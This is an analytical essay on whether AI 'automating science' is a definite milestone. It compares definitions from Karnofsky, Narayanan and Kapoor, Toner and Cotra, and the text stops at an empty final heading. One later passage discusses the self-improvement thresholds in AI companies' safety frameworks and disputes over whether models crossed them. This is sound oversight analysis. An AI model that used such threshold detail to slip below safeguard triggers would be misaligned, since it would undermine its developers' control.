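# Automating science as a milestone: do bottlenecks undermine the milestone itself, or only forecasts of the acceleration that follows?

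## Does "automating science" name a definite capability?

Many forecasts of advanced AI give a date for one milestone, the point at which AI takes over the human work of scientific and technological research. Critics reply that experiments, approvals and physical waits would still hold research up. Such steps are bottlenecks, which hold back a whole process however fast the rest of it becomes. Some critics conclude that reaching the milestone would speed up progress less, or later, than forecasters expect. This is the prediction claim. Others make the definition claim, that because of bottlenecks "automating science" has no definite meaning as something an AI system can or cannot do. People make the definition claim for different reasons. Some object that automation comes in degrees and nobody has specified the degree required. Others argue that whether an AI does a scientist's job depends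 as much on hospitals, regulators and laboratories as on the AI. Still others doubt that anyone could tell when the milestone had been reached. Some of these objections could be right and others wrong, and bottlenecks matter much more to some than to others.

### How much automation counts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, calls AI that could take over research PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". His 2021 post *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* defines it as AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities" needed to speed up progress in science and technology. The definition gives no numbers, so "essentially" could mean 95 percent of those activities or 99.9 percent, and the speed-up could be slight or enormous.

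A critic can use that gap to argue that automated science is not a definite milestone. Researchers have been handing work to machines for generations. Computers now do the calculations, illustrations and simulations, and machines do much of the manufacturing. A scientist from a century ago who visited a present-day laboratory might well say that science was almost fully automated. Yet this automation did not cause an explosion in scientific progress. If the move from 90 percent to 99 percent automation goes the way the earlier moves went, it will take years and feel like ordinary progress. In that case, automated science would not arrive on any particular day, so a forecast could not give a meaningful date for it.

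The numbers are indeed missing, though someone could supply them. The historical step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because it measures today's machines against an old list of tasks. Machines do most of what filled a researcher's week in 1920 but much less of what fills it now, since people moved on to work that the machines could not do. Karnofsky's phrase covers whatever activities still require people, and the visitor from 1920 would find plenty of those. So the percentages for partial automation depend on which list of tasks one uses, but the point at which research requires no people does not.

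Even on a fixed list, the percentages can be misleading. If machines take over a share *a* of the hours needed for a result, people still have to supply 1 − *a* of them, so the same human hours are enough for 1/(1 − *a*) times as many results. That factor is 10 at 90 percent, 100 at 99 percent and 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and it has no limit at 100 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies results per human hour by ten, so a gain of nine percentage points isn't necessarily a small step. Whether the pace of research rises in proportion to either measure depends on what else holds research back.

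Measuring automation with a single percentage also assumes that AI advances along a single line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, and expect AI to go on combining superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. Karnofsky, for example, notes that computers beat the best chess players in 1997, long before any could reliably tell a photograph of a dog from one of a cat. On this view, "90 percent automated" could describe an AI that does all of the mathematics and none of the bench work, or one that does nine tenths of each, and these are very different things to forecast. This makes progress toward the milestone hard to measure, but it is less of a problem for the end point, which is reached once every task has been automated, in whatever order.

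Karnofsky answers the complaint about degree by arguing that some degree of automation would bring scientific progress far faster than any the world has seen. He gives three reasons, though he does not call the claim self-evident or tightly proved. The first is a feedback loop in which better technology makes more AI researchers possible, and they make better technology. The second is what the long record of economic growth suggests would happen if the supply of researchers no longer depended on the human population. The third is how much difference particular inventions could make.

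This answer can be read as defining PASTA in two ways. On the first reading, PASTA is whatever degree of automation brings unprecedented speed. The term then has a meaning, but PASTA accelerates research by definition, and bottlenecks can only make it harder or impossible to reach. On the second, PASTA is a capability, such as the ability to do every research task that people now do, and unprecedented speed is a prediction about what follows, which could turn out to be wrong. A forecaster who switches between the two readings can present the milestone as a capability while assuming the acceleration without arguing for it.

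A threshold defined by effects is also imprecise. *Transformative AI*, an entry in the reference pages of the discussion site LessWrong, separates terms such as AGI (artificial general intelligence), which refer to what an AI can do, from "transformative AI", which refers to an AI's effect on the world, namely a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is unclear how to measure whether a transition is comparable. On common estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, with software as an indispensable part of the later growth. If economic growth is the measure, somebody could argue that ordinary computer programs have already brought about a large enough transition. Specifying a figure, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of world economic growth, would remove the vagueness, but it would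 exclude the futures that many people who use the term care most about, in which AI changes who holds power or which values prevail while output grows by one percent a year.

The same entry quotes an earlier wording of Karnofsky's, from 2016, about AI capable of "fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans". This requires AI to perform every necessary function without help, though only in developing one technology or set of technologies, not in science at large. The wording does without "essentially", but it also means that a single function AI can't perform unaided, however minor, keeps the milestone from being reached.

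Karnofsky grants that "transformative AI" is too loosely defined to give to superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. Yet he estimates a more than 10 percent chance of something PASTA-like enough to qualify by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and about two thirds by 2100. The critic can object that it is unclear what these probabilities refer to if nobody could settle whether the event had happened.

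Forecasts of when AI will automate science have a rough meaning, just as "it will probably be warm by May" does without naming a temperature. A vague forecast can still guide the person who makes it, but two people comparing dates cannot tell whether they disagree about AI or about what "automating science" means.

In a 2017 study that Karnofsky discusses, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers, whose forecasts differed greatly depending on the question. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. Other respondents, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave a median of about 2138. The median for the automation of AI research was about 2104, which is inconsistent with the first figure, since machines that can do every task can do AI research. These gaps are only weak evidence that such milestones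 have no definite content, because the answers scattered even though the questions were fairly definite and close in meaning. Karnofsky's explanation, that the researchers had not thought very hard, fits better and is a reason to distrust their dates.

A more precise milestone may be less relevant to what a forecaster wants to know. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* makes the usual complaint that milestone terms are either vague or beside the point, and adds that the problem may be insurmountable while nobody knows what future AI will be like. For example, the question of when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs is much easier to settle than when it could automate science, but a further forecast is needed to get from remote jobs to whatever one wanted to know, such as how long people have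 to make AI safe.

"Essentially all" would be vague even if every step of research ran equally fast, so the argument from degree does not strictly need bottlenecks. But bottlenecks make the vagueness matter more. If the pace of research rose smoothly with each task that AI took over, automating 95 percent of tasks and automating 99.9 percent would be similar milestones, and a forecaster would not need to be precise about which one was meant. If the pace depends on the last few tasks, the effects of the two may arrive decades apart, and a forecast that says "essentially all" could refer to either.

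### A fact about the AI, or about the world around it

An essay about a related term, AGI, best states the objection that "automating science" is the wrong kind of thing to ask of an AI system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AGI is not a milestone" in May 2025 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They use AGI to mean AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of work. They do not discuss PASTA, so we need to check which steps of their argument also apply to it.

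Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into families and find a fatal flaw in each. Some definitions are based on a system's impact on the world, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like that a system meeting this definition would plainly matter, but they object that it describes the state of the world rather than the system, so nobody could apply it before AI had spread through the economy. Other definitions are based on internals, such as whether the system truly understands causes, plans, or learns new skills as people do. Researchers have found these notoriously hard to check, and systems pass behavioral stand-ins such as the Turing test without the humanlike internals that the test was supposed to reveal. An AI could also transform much of the world long before it was humanlike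 in every respect. The most common definitions are based on behavior in controlled settings, which in practice means benchmark scores. For instance, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about human-machine parity depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and developers can raise their scores on such a benchmark without building anything useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a medical researcher is the part of their argument that matters most for science. To outperform a medical researcher, they argue, an AI would have to do what medical researchers do, including large-scale experiments on people. Society decides whether an AI may run such experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should refuse and will. The AI therefore cannot do the researcher's job, however capable it is. On their argument, doing the job is not a property of the AI, so testing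 the system for it in a laboratory is a category error, which means asking a question about one kind of thing that makes sense only about another.

All of this holds if "automate" means actually doing the work in the world as it stands, but that reading is the weak point. A person can be able to do a job that nobody lets them do, and the same essay depends on this distinction between ability and permission. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI cannot perform the researcher's function "irrespective of the systems' capabilities", which would be odd to say unless a system could have or lack those capabilities before anyone gave it permission to use them. Elsewhere they distinguish capability from the power that people choose to give a system, and call capability "an intrinsic property of an AI system". The medical example therefore shows that performing a function takes more than capability, but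 not that capability is indefinite.

This helps PASTA up to a point, since Karnofsky's definition is about what systems *can* do, while OpenAI's is about what they outperform people at. But PASTA covers the activities *needed* to speed up science and technology, and what is needed depends on the rules. Where the law requires a physician's signature on a trial protocol, signing is a needed activity, and no amount of skill gives an AI a valid signature. If the law were repealed, signing would no longer be needed, even though no AI had changed. So part of the category error carries over to PASTA, but only where the needed human activities include acts of permission.

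The need for someone's consent varies more across research than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest when they say that similar bottlenecks arise in virtually every job and call medicine an extreme case. Trials on patients, experiments on animals, work with dangerous pathogens and the release of modified organisms all require consent. Proving a theorem does not, and a good deal of theoretical and computational work needs little beyond access to computers. An AI that could do all the mathematics would clearly have automated mathematics, even if mathematicians took a while to read the proofs.

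Of their other points, the one about benchmarks applies fully to science. A perfect score on science exams is not the ability to do science, and a milestone defined by exams would have the same flaw. The point about internals barely applies, because nobody who forecasts automated science requires the AI to think as scientists do. Their argument that people are a moving target applies to some definitions. As AI makes some tasks cheap, they write, people shift to tasks that AI has not yet taken over, so AI never quite meets a definition based on "most" valuable work. The same happens in laboratories, but a definition that requires AI to do *all* the human activities avoids the problem, because it leaves no tasks for people to shift to. The largest part of their essay, on the decades that new technologies take to spread through an economy, concerns how soon a capability has effects. Even if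 that part is entirely correct, it doesn't change what "automating science" means.

### Whether anyone could tell

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project. They say building a nuclear weapon made sense as a milestone because an explosion leaves no doubt that the weapon works, and because it immediately changed the war and then the world. They expect AGI to have no capability threshold of particular significance to observe and no immediate impact. They conclude that one could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

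Observability bears on whether the milestone is definite, but impact does not. Even so, a clearly observable endpoint is a high standard, and few scientific goals meet it. Sequencing the human genome seemed as definite as any goal in biology, yet it has several possible completion dates. A draft came in 2000, an official completion that still had gaps in 2003, a gapless sequence that lacked the Y chromosome in 2022, and the Y chromosome in 2023. People could argue about which date counted, but nobody concluded that "sequencing the human genome" had been an empty phrase.

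Karnofsky bases his hopes for an observable milestone on an analogy with heating water. Water at 150° Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, but someone who has watched it warm from 70° can foresee that it will boil at 212°, because temperature has an agreed scale and water has a known boiling point. He admits that he has no such scale or threshold for AI. He would like a chart of how impressive AI systems are, with a line across it for transformative AI, but he concedes that experts would fiercely dispute any choice of vertical axis. He has watched one researcher call a result huge while another called it minor. So he looks to quantities that people can measure, such as the size and cost of AI models. These may give a fair guess at when transformative AI will arrive, but they don't help anyone decide whether it has arrived.

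The same split appeared when OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025. Some commentators called it AGI, and others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two camps had different domains in mind, because the gap between general ability and useful work varies so much across domains. If that is right, people will disagree about automated science in the same way, and mathematicians will say it has arrived while medical researchers see no sign of it.

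Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, offered an explanation in 2026 of why this happens to such terms late rather than early. She argued that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts, and that a fuzzy concept is fine while the thing it describes is still far off. When AI systems could only read zip codes or filter spam, everyone understood roughly what "general" intelligence meant, and the differences between definitions did no harm. They might never have done any if AI had progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, because a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, abilities developed unevenly. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so people who use the word misunderstand one another. Toner points to serious people who declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while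 others put it a decade or more away.

"Automating science" is also less definite than it seemed from a distance. When the prospect was remote, it was enough for the term to mean machines that do research, as opposed to instruments that researchers use. Up close, one person might apply it to an AI that settles open problems without help, while another might withhold it until an AI has taken a drug from first idea to approved treatment. Those events may be many years apart, in large part because of bottlenecks, so bottlenecks support the claim that the term doesn't name a definite capability.

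Toner still sees a use for specific milestones. She advises anyone who expects a sharp change to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. Her first example is fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to AI that rapidly improves itself. This is a narrower and more definite milestone than "automating science". "Fully" specifies the degree of automation, and the milestone covers a single field, where most experiments run on computers, so manual lab work and ethics committees play little part. Despite their doubts about AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor also favor early warning systems for AI that improves itself, and note that definitions of AGI would not capture it. Neither essay offers much support for the view that no capability of this kind could be definite.

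### Capable under what conditions?

A glass can be fragile without ever having broken. Calling it fragile means that it would break under certain conditions, such as being dropped on a stone floor. If it is wrapped in foam, it survives the fall but is still fragile. Skills work in much the same way; for example, a surgeon whose license has lapsed still knows how to operate.

Advocates of the milestone can use this to answer the charge of a category error. An AI's ability to do medical research shows only where people let it do that research, just as a glass's fragility shows only when someone drops it. We can still ask whether the system would produce results as good as those of a hospital's own researchers if it had the staff, equipment and permissions that the hospital gives them. That question has an answer, which depends on the system.

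Some powers, unlike fragility, depend on things outside the object that has them. A key that opens a door can no longer open it once the lock is changed, even though the key is the same. The power to automate science may also depend on fit, in this case between an AI and a set of institutions, so an AI could gain or lose it as the institutions change. It would still be a definite capability if forecasters named the institutions, just as a key's power is definite once the lock is specified. A milestone for the hospitals of 2026 would then differ from one for hospitals that have rewritten their rules.

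The number of conditions needed to define "automating science" depends in part on what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI research on a spectrum between the view that intelligence is one universal capacity, measurable in any system, and the view that it is a collection of diverse capacities that depend on context. Someone who leans toward the first view can hope that an AI able to do one science could do the rest with a little training. Someone who leans toward the second will regard "automating science" as shorthand for a long list of milestones, one for each field and setting, though each of these could be definite.

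Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody will know whether AI could in theory automate real work until it has spread everywhere, because nobody can build a test environment that imitates the world's messiness convincingly enough. Specifying conditions doesn't remove this problem. We can test whether glasses are fragile by breaking a few from the same batch, and something similar is possible with AI. Copies of a model are identical, so we could learn a good deal about how it would perform in other laboratories from a trial in a handful of real ones. This would still be slow, because research projects take years and no two are alike. For experiments that society will never let an AI run, the evidence can only be indirect. So there may be capabilities that an AI definitely has or lacks but that nobody can verify. That would make bets about those capabilities hard to settle, but it is a separate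 objection from the one about whether "automating science" has a definite meaning.

If an AI can design experiments but cannot run them, whether it can "do experimental science" depends on why it cannot run them. If it has no access to a laboratory, like a chemist locked out of the building, the answer depends on what it could do with access. If it has a well-equipped robotic laboratory and botches the procedures, it lacks the ability. If no robot yet exists that can do the handling, the AI has automated only the design of experiments. Karnofsky's definition includes running experiments among the human activities that PASTA must take over, so in that last case the milestone has not been reached. Because "cannot run experiments" describes all of these situations, a claim about whether such an AI can do experimental science needs to specify which one applies.

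An AI that can run experiments but cannot get clearance for them is a harder case. Getting clearance depends partly on how well the applicant writes the protocol, estimates the risks and answers the committee's questions. A committee can test an AI's skill at this by judging its applications without knowing where they came from. The rest depends on the committee's decision, which is not a skill of the applicant. If the committee would approve the same protocol from a human team but refuses it because an AI would be in charge, the AI is capable of the work but lacks permission to do it.

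Any tool could count as automating science if people did everything it couldn't. A sensible limit is parity, which gives the AI the equipment, budget and approvals that a competent human team would get, but nobody to do the research for it. Definitions based on how much output would fall if the people left set a different threshold, because they count everything those people contributed. But parity is enough to answer the objection that "automating science" is meaningless. Under parity, an AI can pass even if it can't get clearance, but it fails if it botches its procedures, and people who disagree about either case can identify why. Bottlenecks leave the term underspecified, badly so in medicine and hardly at all in mathematics.

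Parity is hard to apply to ethics committees. Their review is a human activity, and new treatments do not reach patients without it, so on a literal reading of "all of the human activities" an AI would have to take over the committee's work as well as the applicant's. The AI might read protocols more carefully than the committee does, but it could replace the committee only if someone gave its approval the same force. Testing the AI could not show whether anyone had done so.

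## Definitions that count experiments and institutions

Forecasters disagree about whether the milestone includes work like the ethics committee's. Some definitions exclude all tasks that require physical work or formal approval, while others include them all. A definition can also ignore tasks and measure how much output would fall if the people left, or how much research or economic growth has accelerated. A bottleneck that is irrelevant under one definition can prevent the milestone from being met under another.

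### Work at a desk, and all the rest

The narrowest definitions cover only cognitive work. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organization METR, uses the term for AI that takes over the great bulk of "non-physical work at an expert level", including complicated projects that last for months. In science, such an AI would be a remote researcher. It could read the literature, choose a question, design the experiment and interpret the data, but someone else would have to do the physical lab work.

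This kind of milestone is comparatively easy to test, because nobody has to build a robot or change a law first. But it excludes the experiments, so a forecaster who expects remote researchers by 2030 still has to estimate separately how fast laboratories could keep up with them. The boundary is also less sharp than "non-physical" suggests. A technician who notices that a dish of cells looks wrong is using both judgment and eyesight, and would have trouble saying how much of the job was cognitive. The METR briefing quotes a 1997 definition of AGI that draws the boundary differently. It includes "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, which covers a good deal of work on the factory floor.

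PASTA has no such boundary. It covers all the human activities needed, from handling samples to, on a literal reading, the committee's approval. It leaves out only physical delays that involve no human work, such as the weeks cells take to grow or the years before doctors know which patients relapsed.

### Taking the people away

In early 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. One concerned "(near) full automation of AI R&D", the research and development that produces AI itself. Her definition supposes that the leading AI company fires all its technical staff. AI research is fully automated if the company's "rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks" would then be "slowed down by less than 25%". This is a removal test, which defines automation by how far output would fall without the people.

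Cotra calls the 25 percent pretty arbitrary, and she gave the milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. In her scenario, people would still set broad goals, each worth several years of a person's work, such as finding optimization algorithms that need less data. Thousands of AI agents would then run dozens of experiments across hundreds of processors. The people would be useful, but the work would go on almost as fast without them.

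In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra puts that threshold on a longer scale. She observes that in every major sector of the economy, removing the people would end all output, and always would have. If nobody could farm, combine harvesters would sit idle and we would starve, as our ancestors would have. She calls the first break with this pattern *adequacy*, when machines could produce something without people, though output would still collapse. The next point is *parity*, when removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing the people, even though people would probably still be better at many important subtasks. (This parity compares two workforces, and doesn't mean giving an AI the same equipment and approvals as a human team.) At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. This is already true in chess, where adding a human partner reduces the number of games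 won per dollar.

The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent without machines, and they would fall by 100 percent without farmers. So a large contribution from AI is not evidence that AI can do the work without people.

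Let *B* be the pace of progress when people and AI work together, *A* the pace of AI alone, and *H* the pace of people alone. Removing the people reduces the pace by a fraction 1 − *A*/*B*, and removing the AI reduces it by 1 − *H*/*B*. Adequacy means *A* > 0, parity means *A* > *H*, and supremacy means *A* > *B*. Cotra's 25 percent threshold means *A* > 0.75*B*.

She describes that threshold as somewhat beyond parity, which is right as long as people alone would manage no more than three quarters of the joint pace. If AI added little, for example if *H* were 1.0, *A* 0.9 and *B* 1.1, removing the people would reduce the joint pace by only 18 percent, even though they would still be faster than the AI. Parity is compatible with extreme dependence on people. If *H* were 1.0, *A* 1.1 and *B* 10, the AI alone would be faster than the people alone, but removing the people would reduce the joint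 pace by 89 percent.

When she wrote the post, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached even adequacy. If AI agents replaced all the human researchers and engineers, she expected them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because agents could already run for long periods, instruct other agents and leave notes for one another, and tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

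She applies the same thresholds to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. That gives six milestones in the two domains she expects to set the pace for all the others. She thinks the AIs developed at research supremacy would learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then pass its three milestones at a pace that depends mainly on how quickly somebody could build enough robots and put AI in enough places. At production supremacy, she thinks, human involvement would hinder any physical goal whose achievement an alien referee could confirm, such as sending something into space. This is a much higher bar than self-sufficient AI, which would only have to keep itself running and growing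 without people.

Cotra separates research from production, so she doesn't have to settle how much physical work "AI research" includes. Most AI research experiments run on computers, while production needs mines and factories, and a forecaster can give each its own date. She says the scale works for any sector, including pharmaceuticals. But applying a removal test to drugs requires more decisions about whom to remove than applying one to an AI company.

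### Definitions by effect

Other definitions are based on what changes, regardless of who does the work. The best known is the definition of transformative AI in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when developers could afford the computation to train such a system. As Daniel Kokotajlo quotes it in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, transformative AI is software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", if people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable".

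In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra started from a world economy that doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of about 2.8 percent a year. At ten times that rate, 28 percent, the economy would double in less than three years. Her colleague Tom Davidson restated the definition in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, objected that ratios of growth rates are a misleading measure. His concern is understandable, since a tenfold rise from 0.1 percent a year brings growth to only 1 percent.

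The proviso about profitable use removes one bottleneck, slow adoption, from the definition, so software can be transformative even if companies are late to buy it. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival superpowers hoard most of the world's best AI research, and growth stays where it was. Under the proviso, the hoarded AI could still be transformative. In another, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Few employers would find that profitable, so the AI might not qualify even if it were clever enough to outmaneuver everyone who opposed it. The proviso's treatment of law is less clear, because a use that would make money if it were legal might or might not count as profitable. Physical delays, such as waiting to see whether a tumor grows back, remain bottlenecks under the definition because using AI wherever it is profitable wouldn't shorten them.

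Few other definitions by effect are as precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects several, including one for AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Another combines an effect with a share of automation, requiring AI to transform society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work.

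The leading AI companies use AI's effects as criteria in their safety frameworks, the policies that determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling. The February 2026 version concerned AI that doubles the rate of progress, enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The two might be much the same without bottlenecks, but if researchers all have to wait for the same computers, they could get twice as much done while models improve only slightly faster.

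The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement that either a capability or an effect can meet. The capability (the leading indicator) is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The effect (the lagging indicator) is a generational improvement in models at five times the earlier speed, sustained for several months. Because either is enough, a superhuman research agent would cross the threshold even if a shortage of computers kept it from speeding anything up. A model that reaches a Critical threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

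Thresholds based on effects still need a counterfactual. Progress might double because a company bought twice as many chips, which isn't what Anthropic means by AI doubling the rate of progress. To measure the AI's contribution, someone has to estimate how fast the same staff with the same computers would have progressed without it. In Cotra's terms, this is the slowdown from removing the AI, which is no easier to observe than the slowdown from removing the people.

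### One drug under four definitions

Suppose an AI designs a drug, robots test it on cells, people run the clinical trial, and a regulator approves the drug for sale. Has AI automated drug research?

If the definition counts only cognitive work, the AI may have reached the milestone. That definition includes designing the molecule and excludes drawing blood from patients. But it also includes much of the work of running a trial, such as writing protocols, chasing missing records and deciding whether a side effect is bad enough to stop the trial, as well as most of a regulator's job. If the AI could do all this as well as the people who now do it, it has reached the milestone, even though no patient will get the drug until human staff and officials have acted.

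PASTA has not been reached in this case, because new drugs need trials and people ran this one. The robots in the assay laboratory count in the AI's favor. The years of follow-up don't count against it, but its reliance on nurses and trial managers does.

A removal test has no definite result until somebody specifies the output and the people to remove. If the output is approved drugs, removing the trial staff reduces it to zero, and AI drug research isn't even adequate. If the output is molecules that have passed their assays, the robots can continue the work and the loss may be small. The patients have to stay in either case, since nobody can run a trial without them. Regulators are a harder case because the result depends on whether the law requiring their approval is removed too, as with the physician's signature on a trial protocol. Cotra's definition for AI research avoids most of these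 problems by specifying the technical staff of one company and progress on benchmarks, but a hospital has no equally clear equivalent.

The growth definition doesn't apply to a single drug, but it would apply if the whole economy worked under the same arrangement. If AI designs were good enough for output to grow ten times as fast, the AI would be transformative even though people ran every trial. It would not be transformative if robots ran the trials too but each trial still took six years and growth stayed at 3 percent. The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI don't apply to the drug, because they concern only progress in AI.

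PASTA and the removal tests are the best answers to the definition claim. If a critic says that AI can't have automated drug research while people still run the trials, then neither milestone has been reached, at least if the output is approved drugs. A remaining essential human step is evidence about whether AI has reached the milestone, but it doesn't make the milestone meaningless. The cognitive definition is also definite, but it leaves out the trial, so somebody who cares about new treatments will reasonably find it unsatisfying.

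### What the stricter definitions cost

Counting every essential step makes the milestone more extreme. Cotra gave full automation of AI research a 10 percent chance by the end of 2026. She gave 5 percent to an AI that beats the world's leading expert in any domain at comparable time and cost, and 2.5 percent to self-sufficient AI, which has to maintain its own hardware. She notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Read literally, PASTA requires automating even the slowest field that progress depends on, and in medicine that takes robots and permissions as well as intelligence, so PASTA could arrive long after AI has changed most of science.

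The stricter milestones also depend on deployment. Cotra's thought experiment replaces the staff with "giant teams of AI agents", and how well those teams do depends on who sets them up and which tools and machines they can use. Two companies with the same model could therefore get different results. In a hospital, the result would also depend on what the law lets a machine do. Forecasters can state these conditions, but then they are forecasting decisions by managers and legislators as well as progress in AI.

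The milestone may also be hard to observe. Cotra says that AI research adequacy could pass unnoticed, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. The later thresholds have a similar problem, since the leading company is unlikely to fire its researchers to settle a forecast. A smaller test, such as giving agents one project for a month without human involvement, might detect the quick failure that Cotra expects, in which the agents get stuck within weeks. But it would miss a slow decline in how well the agents choose problems. Her definition also doesn't say how long after the firing to measure, which matters because in the first week a laboratory would still be relying on experiments that the departed staff had planned.

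Effects are not much easier to observe. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months", and has no way to compare one release with another. The post proposes a halt when AI reaches a fixed score on one of METR's tests, as measured by an independent body. This would be easier to check, but it would measure a capability instead of an effect.

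Anthropic has had trouble with both kinds of threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling the threshold out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Within days, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it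 had observed from current models. In the system card for its newest released model, dated the day before, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Even so, Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that an effect had occurred, which defeats much of the purpose of defining a milestone by something observable.

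World economic growth is better measured than AI progress, but Kokotajlo argues that it is a delayed effect of AI capabilities, so the events that matter most could happen before growth speeds up. He gives the example of European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He admits the analogy is loose, but it shows that a transformation can be under way before it appears in growth figures.

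### A milestone that includes its own speed-up

Definitions by effect have a further drawback for anyone who wants to know whether automated science would bring acceleration. If transformative AI means AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, then it brings faster growth by definition, and no evidence about clinical trials could count against that claim. Bottlenecks could delay or prevent transformative AI, but it could not arrive without the faster growth. All that remains to forecast is whether and when any AI will meet the definition.

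PASTA has the same problem if unprecedented speed is read as part of its definition. If AI took over every research task that people now do and progress didn't speed up, a defender could always answer that some needed activity was still missing. If PASTA is read as a capability, the same AI would qualify, and the forecast of acceleration would have failed.

Cotra's 2020 report shows how easy it is to confuse a capability with its effect. Her dates are based on comparisons with biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs or that evolution used, which estimate what it takes to train a capable model. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the forecast depends mostly on these comparisons, and Cotra would probably have used the same ones under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. So the calculation is mostly about when a capability will become affordable,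 while the milestone's name implies a tenfold effect. Cotra partly allowed for this difference. According to the same summary, she thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near term because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation.

Removal tests don't measure how much research has accelerated, as a hypothetical example shows. If today's pace of research is 1.0, people working with AI might reach 1.3 and AI alone 1.0. Removing the people would then slow research by 0.3 out of 1.3, or 23 percent. That is within Cotra's limit of 25 percent, so research would be fully automated by her definition. Yet it would go only 30 percent faster than today with the people, and no faster without them. The same 23 percent loss could also accompany a tenfold speed-up, and research could run at five times today's pace while failing even the test of adequacy.

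| People and AI together | AI alone | Cost of removing the people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 23 percent |
| 13 | 10 | 23 percent |
| 5 | 0 | 100 percent |

The last row describes research in which AI has made nearly everything faster but people still do one essential step. If AI helps at all, a smaller speedup with people still involved has to come before any removal milestone. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates acceleration from closeness to milestones, noting that AIs which are more useful for AI research speed up AI progress and are also a sign that various milestones are closer. The removal test doesn't measure acceleration, because it compares AI alone with people and AI together rather than comparing either of them with the past.

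Cotra thinks progress would accelerate massively after parity and bring research supremacy within another year, because there will then effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. Her prediction doesn't follow from the definition of parity. When parity first arrives, the AI workforce alone makes progress only about as fast as the human workforce alone. If millions of AI researchers as good as people make progress no faster than thousands of people, something else must be holding them back, perhaps the supply of computers, and adding more researchers may not help much. If nothing else is holding them back, each AI researcher must at first contribute far less, on average, than a human one.

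Her prediction could still be right. People and AI would be working together at parity, and complements can achieve far more together than either does alone. The AI would also keep improving and growing in number, while the number of human researchers could hardly keep pace. Both arguments hold only if the extra research labor speeds up progress, and that depends on how much adding researchers helps AI research without also adding more of everything else.

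## Why nearly complete automation may speed research up only a little

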